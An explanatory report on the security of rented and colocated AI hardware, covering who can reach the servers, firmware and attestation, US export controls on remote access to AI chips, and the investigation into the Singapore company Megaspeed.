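# Security of rented and colocated AI hardware: backdoors, third-party access and supply-chain verification

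## How rented and shared AI data centres work

An AI data centre houses servers with accelerators, the chips (mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs) that do the calculations for training and running AI models. The company using a server often rents it from another company, which often rents space in a building owned by a third. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, for example, rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a chip commonly used as a unit of comparison, and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and that they owned very little of it.

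Renting AI chips is not a purely commercial matter, because the United States, home of the biggest GPU designers, limits who may have them, above all in China. Restricted compute is computing power from AI chips that certain users may not lawfully buy, or may not use without a licence. An unauthorised user is a person or company that uses restricted compute without the permission that the law or the owner requires. The security problem is how such a user could still gain access to the machines, and who along the chain could notice.

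### The parties and what each can reach

Eight parties can be involved with one rented chip. They include the operator, a company that runs the data centre day to day but may own neither the building nor the chips, and tenants, companies that rent space or machines there. Several of the eight parties can alter firmware, the software that is stored in a device and runs beneath the operating system.

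| Party | What it can touch | What it can see and log |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The chip's design and its firmware | Serial numbers and the first buyer; usually little after the sale |
| Server maker | Every board and firmware image before shipping | What it built and where it sent it |
| Reseller | The crated server, between factory and site | Its own buyer and a delivery address |
| Chip owner | The whole server, through staff or contractors | Power draw, faults, firmware versions, the name on the rental contract |
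| Landlord | The building, its power and its cooling | Entry records, camera footage, electricity use |
| Operator | Racks, cables and often the servers | Visits, repairs, alarms, sometimes the volume of network traffic |
| Tenant | Its own software; on some rentals, firmware too | Its own jobs and its own customers' accounts |
| Tenant's customer | A login or a programming interface | Its own requests and results |

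In practice, one company fills several of these roles. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, CoreWeave buys GPUs only from Nvidia, installs them in 43 data centres and rents them to AI developers. It leases or licenses its existing data centre space and does not control how those third-party facilities operate. Depending on the lease and the number of other tenants, it may not control the backup generators and fuel tanks either. CoreWeave reviews its landlords' security measures but warns investors that it cannot ensure those measures will be enough. It is only beginning to develop its own sites, starting with a joint venture in New Jersey.

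Landlords may know little about the machines they house. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* observes that operators who only hosted other people's servers may have assumed that export controls did not concern them. It advises them to find out which GPUs are in the building, who owns them, and who has access to them and why, counting sub-tenants, repair staff, visitors and inspectors. This advice suggests that operators do not routinely know these things. The landlord can see who enters the building but not what the servers compute, and the chip owner has the customer's name on a contract. The tenant knows whom it is working for, but a dishonest tenant has the most reason to hide it.

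### Types of tenancy

In a single-owner site, one company owns the building and the machines in it. Google (2024) describes designing its own server boards and security chips and protecting its own data centres with biometric checks, metal detectors and laser-based intrusion detection. Google also keeps some servers in other companies' data centres, where it adds its own cameras, metal detectors and biometric checks to the landlord's. Most smaller tenants probably could not do the same.

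In colocation, companies keep their own servers in a building run by a landlord, who supplies power, cooling and network connections. Some tenants rent a single rack in a shared building, while others rent a whole hall or building. The difference matters for security because a tenant that rents the whole building still has a landlord but doesn't share the building with other tenants.

Bare-metal rental means renting a whole physical server, with control of its operating system and sometimes its firmware. CoreWeave rents out servers this way, without a hypervisor (the software that divides one machine into several virtual ones), and uses separate network processors to keep its customers apart. This gives customers more speed but removes one of the places from which the provider could monitor or limit what they do. Bare-metal access also creates a risk for the next customer to rent the machine.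 *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists it as one of the ways an attacker could gain enough control of a server to plant code in the firmware that starts it.

A cloud provider keeps the hardware and sells customers a virtual machine that uses part of it, or only the answers from a model running on it. Google spreads its customers' data across tens of thousands of shared machines unless a customer asks for a dedicated one. Providers can see more with cloud services than with any other arrangement. If a provider sells a model's answers, it can log every request and response.

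Several of these arrangements can apply to the same server. CoreWeave is a tenant of its landlords and a provider to its customers, who may resell the computing. Three different parties can therefore each be correctly described as the server's tenant.

### How much computing sits in rented space

Shah and Feldman (2026) write in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, an essay published by the national security site Lawfare, that colocation accounts for more than 90 percent of the world's "public" data centres and roughly a fifth of global computing capacity. Other sources support both figures, but the first is a share of public facilities and the second is a share of all computing capacity.

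The 90 percent figure matches ABI Research's *How Many Data Centers Are There and Where Are They Being Built?* (2024), which forecast 5,544 colocation sites among 6,111 public data centres in 2025. "Public" there means colocation sites plus the sites of six large cloud companies, so the total excludes data centres that ordinary companies run for themselves. The forecast also counts buildings regardless of their size. ABI Research's *Number of Colocation Data Centers by Region, 2026-2035* (2026) starts from only 3,874 colocation sites. The colocation share would still be 87 percent using the older number of cloud sites, so it appears more stable than the site count.

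Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* breaks down the world's data centre capacity at the end of 2025. Hyperscale operators, the largest cloud and internet companies, had 48 percent, while 32 percent was on companies' own premises and 20 percent, the same fifth given by Shah and Feldman, was in other colocation facilities. A little over 40 percent of the hyperscale capacity was also in leased buildings, which adds another 19 or 20 percentage points and brings leased space to nearly two-fifths of the total. The 20 percent figure may still be the better guide to how much computing shares a building with other tenants, since a cloud company can lease an entire building.

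All of this concerns data centres in general. Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that at the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the AI computing power it tracks, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These figures don't show how many AI chips are in colocation data centres.

### Inside one AI server

Nvidia's DGX B300 is one example of an AI server. According to Nvidia's documentation, it weighs 168 kilograms, is 44 centimetres high and draws 14.5 kilowatts, about what eleven American homes use. Eight GPUs, each with 288 gigabytes of fast memory, do the heavy arithmetic. Two Intel processors act as the host, which runs the operating system, passes work to the GPUs and has two terabytes of ordinary memory. Eight network cards, each carrying up to 800 gigabits a second, connect the GPUs to those in other servers so that thousands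 of chips can train one model together. Two more network processors connect the server to storage and management networks.

Administrators can control a server remotely, even when it is switched off, through its baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the motherboard. In the DGX B300, the BMC sits on a replaceable module and has its own network socket. It gives an administrator a remote keyboard, screen and mouse, and can attach remote storage. If fewer than three of the twelve power supplies work, the server will not start, but the BMC remains available.

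Guo and Tomlinson list what a BMC can do: change boot settings, install firmware, decide how the machine starts, and collect readings of temperature, power draw and fan speed. BMCs connect to a management network separate from the one that carries tenants' data. Anyone who controls that network has control over the servers at a level below their operating systems, which is why the flaws that researchers keep finding in BMCs matter so much. BMC readings can also show that a supposedly idle server is working hard, provided that someone checks them and nobody has tampered with the BMC.

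Firmware also runs in the GPUs, the network cards, the storage controllers and the chip that starts the machine. Malicious firmware can remain after the operating system is reinstalled and the disk is replaced, so a provider that wipes the drives between tenants may not remove it.

Anyone with physical access to a server may be able to tamper with it. The motherboard and GPU tray of the DGX B300 slide out on rails for easy repair, which also makes it quicker to swap parts maliciously. Google (2024) points out that in a conventional data centre, anyone on the floor can plug a USB stick into an exposed port. Google says it removes or disables such ports, locks some racks and collects alerts from BMCs and tamper sensors. If a rack door alarm coincides with a signal that someone has opened a server's case, its systems can wipe sensitive data and cut the rack off from the network. This is Google's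 account of its own practice, and a rented rack in an ordinary colocation hall may have none of these protections.

### Root of trust, attestation and confidential computing

A tenant who cannot physically inspect a server needs another way to verify what it is. The usual starting point is a root of trust, a component that is assumed to work correctly and on which all other checks of the machine depend. It is typically a small security chip that holds cryptographic keys and checks each piece of software before the machine runs it. If the root of trust is faulty, none of the checks that depend on it can be relied on.

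In attestation, a machine produces a signed report of the hardware and software it is running. A remote party checks the signature against a key it already trusts and compares the report with the configuration it expects. Google uses attestation inside its own network, where only machines running the intended software and firmware can obtain the credentials they need to communicate. An attestation report does not by itself establish who is paying for the machine or which country it is in.

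Confidential computing means running work in a protected, encrypted part of a processor so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter it. Google describes it as isolation from Google's own administrative privileges. It addresses part of what Guo and Tomlinson call a three-way "trust dilemma", in which tenants want their data kept private, model owners want their models protected, and operators need protection from whatever tenants bring in. But it makes protecting operators harder, because they cannot read a dishonest tenant's work either. It also depends on the security of the underlying hardware, which researchers have defeated in the laboratory.

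### Four routes to an unauthorised user

An unauthorised user could gain access to restricted compute through a customer who misrepresents their identity, chips moved elsewhere, a person with physical access, or a hidden backdoor.

A customer can deceive a provider without moving any chips. A company signs a lease, passes the provider's know-your-customer check (in which the supplier must establish who the customer is, who owns it and who will use the service), and then works for someone the provider would have refused. The chips stay at the location recorded in the paperwork, so an inspector who counts servers finds nothing wrong. Greenberg Traurig recommends regular certificates from customers about their use of the machines, together with audit rights. Certificates give little protection against a customer who is prepared to lie, and audit rights help only if the landlord uses them. Whether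 a given lease breaks the law depends on rules that the US government has rewritten more than once since January 2025.

Diversion is moving chips to a place or an owner other than the one declared to the seller or the government. It can happen before installation, while a reseller holds the chips, or afterwards, when someone removes servers from a data centre. Counting the hardware at the declared site helps detect diversion because some of it will be missing, but someone has to visit the site and be able to tell genuine machines from substitutes.

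Technicians, guards and neighbouring tenants have physical access to hardware they don't own. Shah and Feldman argue that short-term local contractors swap servers constantly, and that one could plant a listening device or replace a component with an altered one. This is plausible, but their essay cites no case of it in a shared AI data centre and focuses mainly on stolen data. To obtain computing power through physical access, an intruder would have to carry chips away, which amounts to diversion, or set up a lasting remote connection.

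A hidden backdoor is such a connection built into the equipment. It may be a hardware trojan, which is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry made during design or manufacture, or an implant, which is a malicious component or firmware change added later. Guo and Tomlinson warn that nation-states target servers, accelerators and networking gear for this purpose, but the supply-chain attacks they name are all in software. A backdoor that provides computing power has to do more than one that leaks a password, because someone must start jobs through it, keep them running and get the results out, on machines whose owner pays for the electricity and expects to use the chips.

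### Stealing computing power and stealing weights

Much writing on data centre security is about the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief needs to copy them only once. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and would fit on one of the eight 3.84-terabyte data drives in a DGX B300 server. The owner would still have the original and might never notice the theft.

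Model weights are a file that can be copied, but an unauthorised user of computing power has to occupy the chips for as long as the work lasts. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, during which they draw power and are unavailable to anyone else. Brief physical access therefore suits a thief who wants weights, but someone who wants computing power is better served by leasing chips without attracting attention. Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security sites can limit the rate at which data leaves the building. This slows the theft of a large file but does much less against a paying customer whose traffic looks like everybody else's. A thief who steals a large model also needs computing power, because the model has to run on accelerators.

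### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on the four routes varies widely in strength. Court files and settlements record what particular people did or are accused of doing, mostly smuggling and false declarations, and cover only the schemes that investigators found. Trade and rental records can suggest the size of the flow, but only with assumptions about which shipments and leases were improper. Inspections of working servers have found real flaws but do not prove that anyone exploited them. Laboratory experiments show that an attack or a detection method works on the equipment tested, at a known cost, but experimenters often have more time and access than an intruder would get. The remaining sources are expert assessments, which are informed judgement, and design studies of safer systems, many of which nobody has yet built at full scale.

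## Rules on who may use restricted compute

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an Nvidia H100 could usually rent one lawfully in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, now requires a licence for large rentals of this kind under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The regulation took effect on 19 November 2026 as an "interim final rule", so it already binds companies while the government takes comments on it until 19 January 2027.

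BIS uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where nearly everyone else uses "artificial intelligence", or "AI". This follows an executive order that changed the government's vocabulary. The "SI semiconductors" in the rule are ordinary AI chips such as the H100, and the term does not refer to hypothetical machines smarter than people.

### How renting stayed outside the export rules

Export controls cover goods, software and technology that cross a border. Someone who rents a chip over the internet receives none of these, only the results of a calculation. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an advisory opinion in 2009 that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity in this way, and reaffirmed it in 2014. The opinion became much more important in October 2022, when the US began to restrict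 sales of advanced AI chips to China.

Since November 2023, a further rule has required a licence to send restricted chips anywhere in the world to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another listed country. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could no longer buy H100s without a licence, but it could still rent them from an unrelated company there. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the November 2026 rule as closing this gap, and names Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, as a suspected seller of such access.

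In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the "diffusion rule"). It would have required licences for AI chips worldwide and limited how much computing power most countries could import. Data centre companies could have obtained a standing authorisation instead if they met conditions that included physical security, cybersecurity and reporting. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds it. The diffusion rule was the most ambitious attempt so far to make access to chips depend on how well a data centre protects them, while under its replacement access depends mainly on who the customers are.

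In January 2026 the government also loosened its policy on selling chips directly to China. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), BIS considers licences case by case for chips up to roughly the power of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers. The buyer must run know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and applicants must list certain remote users. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the product before export. The test can confirm that a chip is no more powerful than its licence allows, but it cannot control who uses the chip after export.

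### What the November 2026 rule requires

Anyone who exports or re-exports a restricted chip, or transfers one within a foreign country, now needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that it is going to a data centre that will supply significant computing power, directly or indirectly, to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. BIS will consider licence applications case by case.

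Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, as well as certainty, and the government can infer that awareness from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. A chip seller that suspects a Malaysian buyer is working for a Chinese developer therefore does not protect itself by declining to ask. But if the seller makes a reasonable inquiry and the buyer skilfully deceives it, the seller probably lacks the knowledge that would trigger the requirement.

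The rule controls the movement of chips, not remote logins to them. It still covers data centres that already have their chips, because the export regulations treat a new use or a new user inside a foreign country as a kind of transfer. For example, if a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local banks and later starts renting them in large numbers to a Chinese AI developer, the change needs a licence. The data centre's owner or operator, or another party making the transfer, must apply for it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that the duty applies whether or not that party took part in the original sale. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the requirement, because the exemption that often covers foreign products with only a small share of controlled American parts does not apply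 here.

The same design seems to leave out data centres inside the United States. BIS says the control applies to data centres "wherever located", but a chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Virginia has not been exported, and the rule's summary refers to overseas data centres. A Chinese company renting chips in Virginia may therefore fall outside this control, which is one reason some members of Congress want a new law.

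The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) that they had never seen BIS issue a rule it did not write. BIS will still have to interpret the rule and decide on the licences.

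### The threshold, counted in chips

Computing power becomes "significant" above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), added up over all the chips involved. TPP is the US government's measure of a chip's power. It is roughly the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

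1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

The H100 is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so the answer is the same. Nvidia often advertises twice these speeds by assuming that the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros, but the official measure ignores this shortcut. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives just under 758, so a data centre can supply up to 757 H100s without crossing the line. With eight GPUs in each server, the 95th server crosses it.

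Fewer of the newer chips fit under the threshold. Nvidia rates the eight GPUs in a DGX B300, the server described in the previous section, at 108,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, or 13,500 trillion each. Multiplying by four gives a TPP of 54,000 per GPU, so 223 B300s exceed the threshold. They would fit in 28 servers drawing only about 400 kilowatts.

The two clusters have the same TPP, but on 8-bit numbers the 222 B300s are about a third slower than the 757 H100s. TPP uses a chip's highest score, and the B300 gets its highest score on 4-bit numbers, which suit running a finished model better than training one. The fixed threshold is therefore somewhat stricter on new chips than on old ones, at least for developers who train with 8-bit numbers.

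TPP also measures speed, not total work, so a customer below the threshold can still do a lot of computing over time. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. A customer with 757 of these chips could do that much work in about five months without reaching the threshold. That wouldn't be enough to compete with OpenAI or Anthropic, which each use the equivalent of more than a million H100s.

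The rule adds together "linked data centers", so a provider cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two unrelated providers in different cities would presumably not count as linked, so a customer could rent 700 H100s from each. Splitting the chips this way is a handicap for training, because they have to exchange data constantly and long-distance connections are slow. It matters much less for running a trained model, since each site can handle its own share of the requests.

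It's less clear how to count several customers in one building. Wiley describes the threshold in terms of computing supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural. The difference would matter to a data centre with four unrelated Chinese customers who each rent 500 H100s. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on how aggregation works, and suggests that firms with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

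### Exempt uses and existing customers

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. BIS reasons that these do not pose the same threat to national security. However, several of China's largest internet companies run recommender systems and also develop advanced AI models, on much the same hardware. A provider that rents out bare-metal servers cannot easily tell which of the two its customer is doing. Unless it monitors the machines, which the customer may refuse to allow, it has to rely on what the customer tells it.

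Data centres that were already supplying significant computing to Chinese companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Applying within that time isn't enough, so operators depend on how fast BIS processes their applications. Those that miss the date "face future export restrictions", which presumably means difficulty in buying more American chips. An operator could reasonably object that it had relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "significant but contestable".

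### Five countries that now need licences

The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Exporters that file certain reports do not need a licence to supply companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without the licence that a Malaysian competitor there would need.

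In these five countries, a seller has to apply for a licence even if it has no reason to suspect a Chinese customer, so the US government has a chance to examine the local buyer before the chips leave. The control on remote access does not always provide that chance, because a seller without such a suspicion has no reason to apply for a licence under it. BIS also threatens import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system for governments that tolerate evasion.

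### What an operator has to find out

Suppose that a company registered in Singapore asks a data centre in Johor for 1,000 H100s. BIS expects the operator to carry out "robust due diligence", including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. Registration papers are not enough, because the test is where the company has its headquarters, not where it is incorporated. The operator has to trace the company's ownership up to its ultimate parent, through any intermediate holding company in a place such as the Cayman Islands, and then find out where the parent has its headquarters.

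Even a complete ownership chart doesn't show who will use the computing. The rule covers computing supplied "to or for" a Chinese company, so an entirely Singaporean customer may still need a licence if it resells everything to a developer in Hangzhou. The operator needs to know who the customer's own customers are and roughly how much each will use. It also needs to ask again periodically, since a sale of the company or a new subtenant can change the answer.

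Ordinary know-your-customer checks can establish much of this. An operator can confirm that the directors exist, check their names against government blacklists, and see whether the customer has the staff, premises and income expected of a business its apparent size. The threshold helps by limiting how many customers need this much attention. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour for each H100, a customer just below the threshold pays about $13 million a year. That is enough for the provider to afford an investigation, but it also gives the provider an incentive not to investigate too closely.

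The checks are much weaker against a customer that has arranged its affairs to pass them. A friend or employee can hold shares on someone else's behalf, and in many countries no public register would reveal it. In September 2025, BIS extended its main blacklist, the Entity List, to companies at least half owned by listed ones, and warned of "opaque ownership structures and limited access to accurate ownership data" (quoted by the risk-data company Kharon). Two months later it suspended the extension for a year. Technical signs such as the origin of payments and connections can help, but both may lead only to a reseller's office in a third country. A well-documented file therefore shows that the operator asked the right questions, but it is weaker evidence of who is using the chips, and is probably weakest for the customers who matter most.

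### Where the landlord stands

A colocation landlord who supplies only space, power and cooling does not sell computing, so in most cases the natural applicant for a licence would seem to be the chip owner or the company renting out the servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a similar view in its published answers on the diffusion rule. It recognised that different companies might own the building, guard it, own the chips and use them, and said that the chip owner should apply for the authorisation. But the diffusion rule no longer applies, and the new one refers to the "owner, operator of the overseas data center". A landlord that owns the building could well worry that this phrase covers it.

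A landlord could also break the rules even if someone else should have applied for a licence. An older provision of the export regulations forbids anyone to store or service a controlled item while knowing that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. Keeping servers powered and cooled seems to count as storing and servicing them, so a landlord that learns its tenant is secretly supplying a Chinese developer would risk a violation by continuing to host the servers. Knowledge includes deliberate avoidance of the facts, so a policy of never asking tenants about their business is a poor defence.

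Local governments have begun to give landlords more specific instructions. In *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, Tan (2026) reports that the Malaysian Investment Development Authority will advise every data centre operator in the country not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies that the US recently added to the Entity List, including Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary. A landlord can check seven names in minutes, but the people behind a listed company can quickly register a new one, so the list is most useful against existing tenants.

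### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind these controls, so that BIS could regulate remote access itself. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, this power would apply where use of the item being accessed "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy. BIS could then require a licence even when no hardware is transferred. The bill could also cover chips that never leave the US. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the bill's aim as bringing some foreign use of US-hosted computers under export controls.

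The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). The bill appears to be still waiting in the Senate, which has a counterpart, S. 3519. Wise, in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), says cloud companies should expect to verify foreign customers more closely and document individual transactions if the bill becomes law. A separate proposal, the Chip Security Act, is about establishing where a chip is rather than who uses it.

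### The dispute over controlling rental

The main argument for controlling rental is that a model trained on rented chips is as capable as one trained on chips its developer owns, so restricting purchases achieves little if renting remains easy. The Institute for Security and Technology calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot get the chips themselves. BIS argues that large amounts of computing could help an adversary develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) and said that China had been exploiting such loopholes for years.

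One reply is that renting gives the United States more control than ownership does, because a provider can cut off a tenant within minutes, while nobody can switch off a server in Shenzhen by cancelling a contract. Someone who cares mostly about keeping leverage over Chinese developers might therefore prefer them to rent. I think this is a good argument for permitting open, licensed rentals, which the case-by-case policy leaves room for.

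It is a much weaker argument for leaving rental uncontrolled, because a provider has no leverage over a tenant whose identity it does not know.

The January 2026 policy on direct sales makes the American position harder to explain. A Chinese company can now seek a licence to buy H200s, which have the same TPP as H100s, while a Malaysian data centre needs a licence to rent 758 of them to that company. BIS decides both kinds of application case by case, so the two policies do not strictly contradict each other. But if it approved sales readily and refused rentals, it would steer Chinese developers towards buying chips, which leaves the US with less control than renting does.

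Other critics worry about harm to the United States. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* argues that the Remote Access Security Act and a related bill would probably hinder adversaries but also limit AI development in the US. Cloud companies would lose some customers and spend more on checking the others. The effect depends on how many large customers have Chinese owners, since the threshold exempts small customers.

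The most common objection is that controls push customers towards Chinese suppliers, above all Huawei, which makes its own AI chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a similar argument about chip sales in 2025, calling the export controls a failure that had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips faster. For Chinese developers, the effect depends on whether Chinese chipmakers can produce more. If those chipmakers already sell everything they can make, a developer who loses access to rented H100s mostly goes without in the short run, although the extra demand gives Huawei and others more reason to build factories.

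Data centre companies in places such as Malaysia and Brazil have no Chinese parent and may have no Chinese customers, but they now have to wait for an American licence while their American competitors do not. If the licences are slow or unpredictable, some of these companies could turn to Huawei for hardware that comes without US conditions, and BIS would then have no say over who rents it.

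## Investigations and prosecutions

Renting restricted chips to a Chinese company outside China was generally lawful until November 2026, so the largest known rentals have led to news stories rather than court cases. The prosecutions concern servers allegedly sent to China under false paperwork. Under the Trump administration, prosecutors had charged seventeen people in six investigations by 16 November 2026, over alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars, according to the *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026). Few of those charged are known to have admitted anything.

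That statement concerned Megaspeed, the Singapore data centre company. Its case is the hardest to classify because it rented chips to Chinese customers, which was lawful at the time, but may also have illegally helped send chips to China.

### What Megaspeed bought and who owned it

Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company with state investors. Its Malaysian subsidiary soon bought nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia's most advanced products. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* traced the purchases through commercial trade records. Most of the products came from Aivres Systems, the Californian arm of Inspur, a Chinese company that the US had sanctioned for supplying China's military. Aivres could lawfully buy from Nvidia because it was an American company, and could resell the products if it followed the export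 rules, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of the Times investigation, *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*.

The total value of imports had grown to at least $4.6 billion by November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures reported by Thairath Online and based on Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. The imports included about 136,000 chips, more than half of them from Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation at the time.

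Nvidia said that Megaspeed was wholly owned by a company based outside China and had no shareholders in China. The Times traced its ownership to shell companies run from Shanghai. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks through public records, describes a web of owners who may have ties to China. If Megaspeed's real parent was in Shanghai, its purchases may have been unlawful under the 2023 rule on buyers with Chinese parents, even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. No court has ruled on this.

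A visit to the company's offices would also have raised questions. The Times found two employees in Singapore who did not know what their company did, and a small Malaysian storefront with no engineers. Few companies that small spend billions of dollars on chips, although these findings are weak evidence on their own, since a company that leases data centre space and hires contractors doesn't need many staff.

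### Chips in crates

Megaspeed sent its purchases to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that Tom's Hardware attributes to Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary. At one Malaysian site, Megaspeed was a tenant of Bridge Data Centres, which belongs to the American investment firm Bain Capital.

Megaspeed's main customer seems to have been Alibaba, the Chinese internet company. Bloomberg named Alibaba as a key client, and *MegaSpeed*, a short review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, calls it the primary customer. The reviewers could not get access to any of Megaspeed's cloud services for testing. This could be because Alibaba had rented everything, or because many of the chips were somewhere else.

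In late 2024, BIS inspectors visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre and reportedly found Nvidia servers still sealed in their crates. AI chips lose value quickly, so owners normally want them running as soon as possible, and the inspectors suspected that someone was about to ship these servers elsewhere. There are innocent explanations, such as a building still waiting for its power supply. A single inspection is also limited evidence, because crated servers could be moved out the following week.

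Bloomberg later compared the imports with what it could establish about Megaspeed's data centres. According to Epoch AI's summary, Bloomberg found tens of thousands fewer chips at the Malaysian sites than Megaspeed had imported. Tom's Hardware reports that Bloomberg compared the imports partly with the capacity Megaspeed itself had declared. The gap could mean diversion, but it could also come from chips in storage, sites the reporters missed, or customs entries that count a shipment twice as it passes between the two countries.

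A physical inventory that checked every serial number against Nvidia's and the server makers' sales records would settle much of this. Megaspeed says it has hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its GPUs, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The company also says it takes its export control obligations "extremely seriously" and has cooperated with the US authorities. An inventory that Megaspeed pays for would be much stronger evidence if BIS could repeat part of it unannounced.

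### The check of June 2025

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. In an end-use check, US officials visit a site to see whether an exported item is where the exporter said it would be and whether the buyer is using it as declared.

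The two governments describe the visit differently. The American statement calls it an enforcement action and says Singaporean law enforcement took part. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) calls it a voluntary "post-shipment verification" on 24 June. It says Singapore's police interviewed Alice Huang that day for their own investigation, which had begun in February, and that this was when Singapore first learned of American interest in the company.

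Neither account gives the inspectors' findings. The check probably took place at Megaspeed's offices in Singapore, where the inspectors could question managers and read documents but could not count servers in Malaysia. Singapore's police also needed records from other countries to find out whether the servers, which had passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia, had then gone somewhere else. They asked for information about Supermicro, the American server maker, and say that the company cooperated only to a limited extent. From July 2025 they repeatedly asked the US authorities for help and received little. One possible reason is that American prosecutors were preparing a case against Supermicro's co-founder and did not want to reveal it.

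In February 2026 the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the suspected false declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed, for which she received a warning and a ban on returning. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

### Nvidia's position

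When the Times published its investigation, Nvidia said its checks had shown no sign of diversion. It had already stopped selling to Megaspeed, but the public did not learn this until the joint statement of November 2026. The two positions are compatible, since a supplier can stop selling as a precaution during an investigation, but Nvidia's public answer left out a fact that any landlord or lender dealing with Megaspeed would have wanted to know. In April 2026, about ten months after Nvidia's decision, Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* reported that Bridge Data Centres had removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian site and given the space to another cloud provider.

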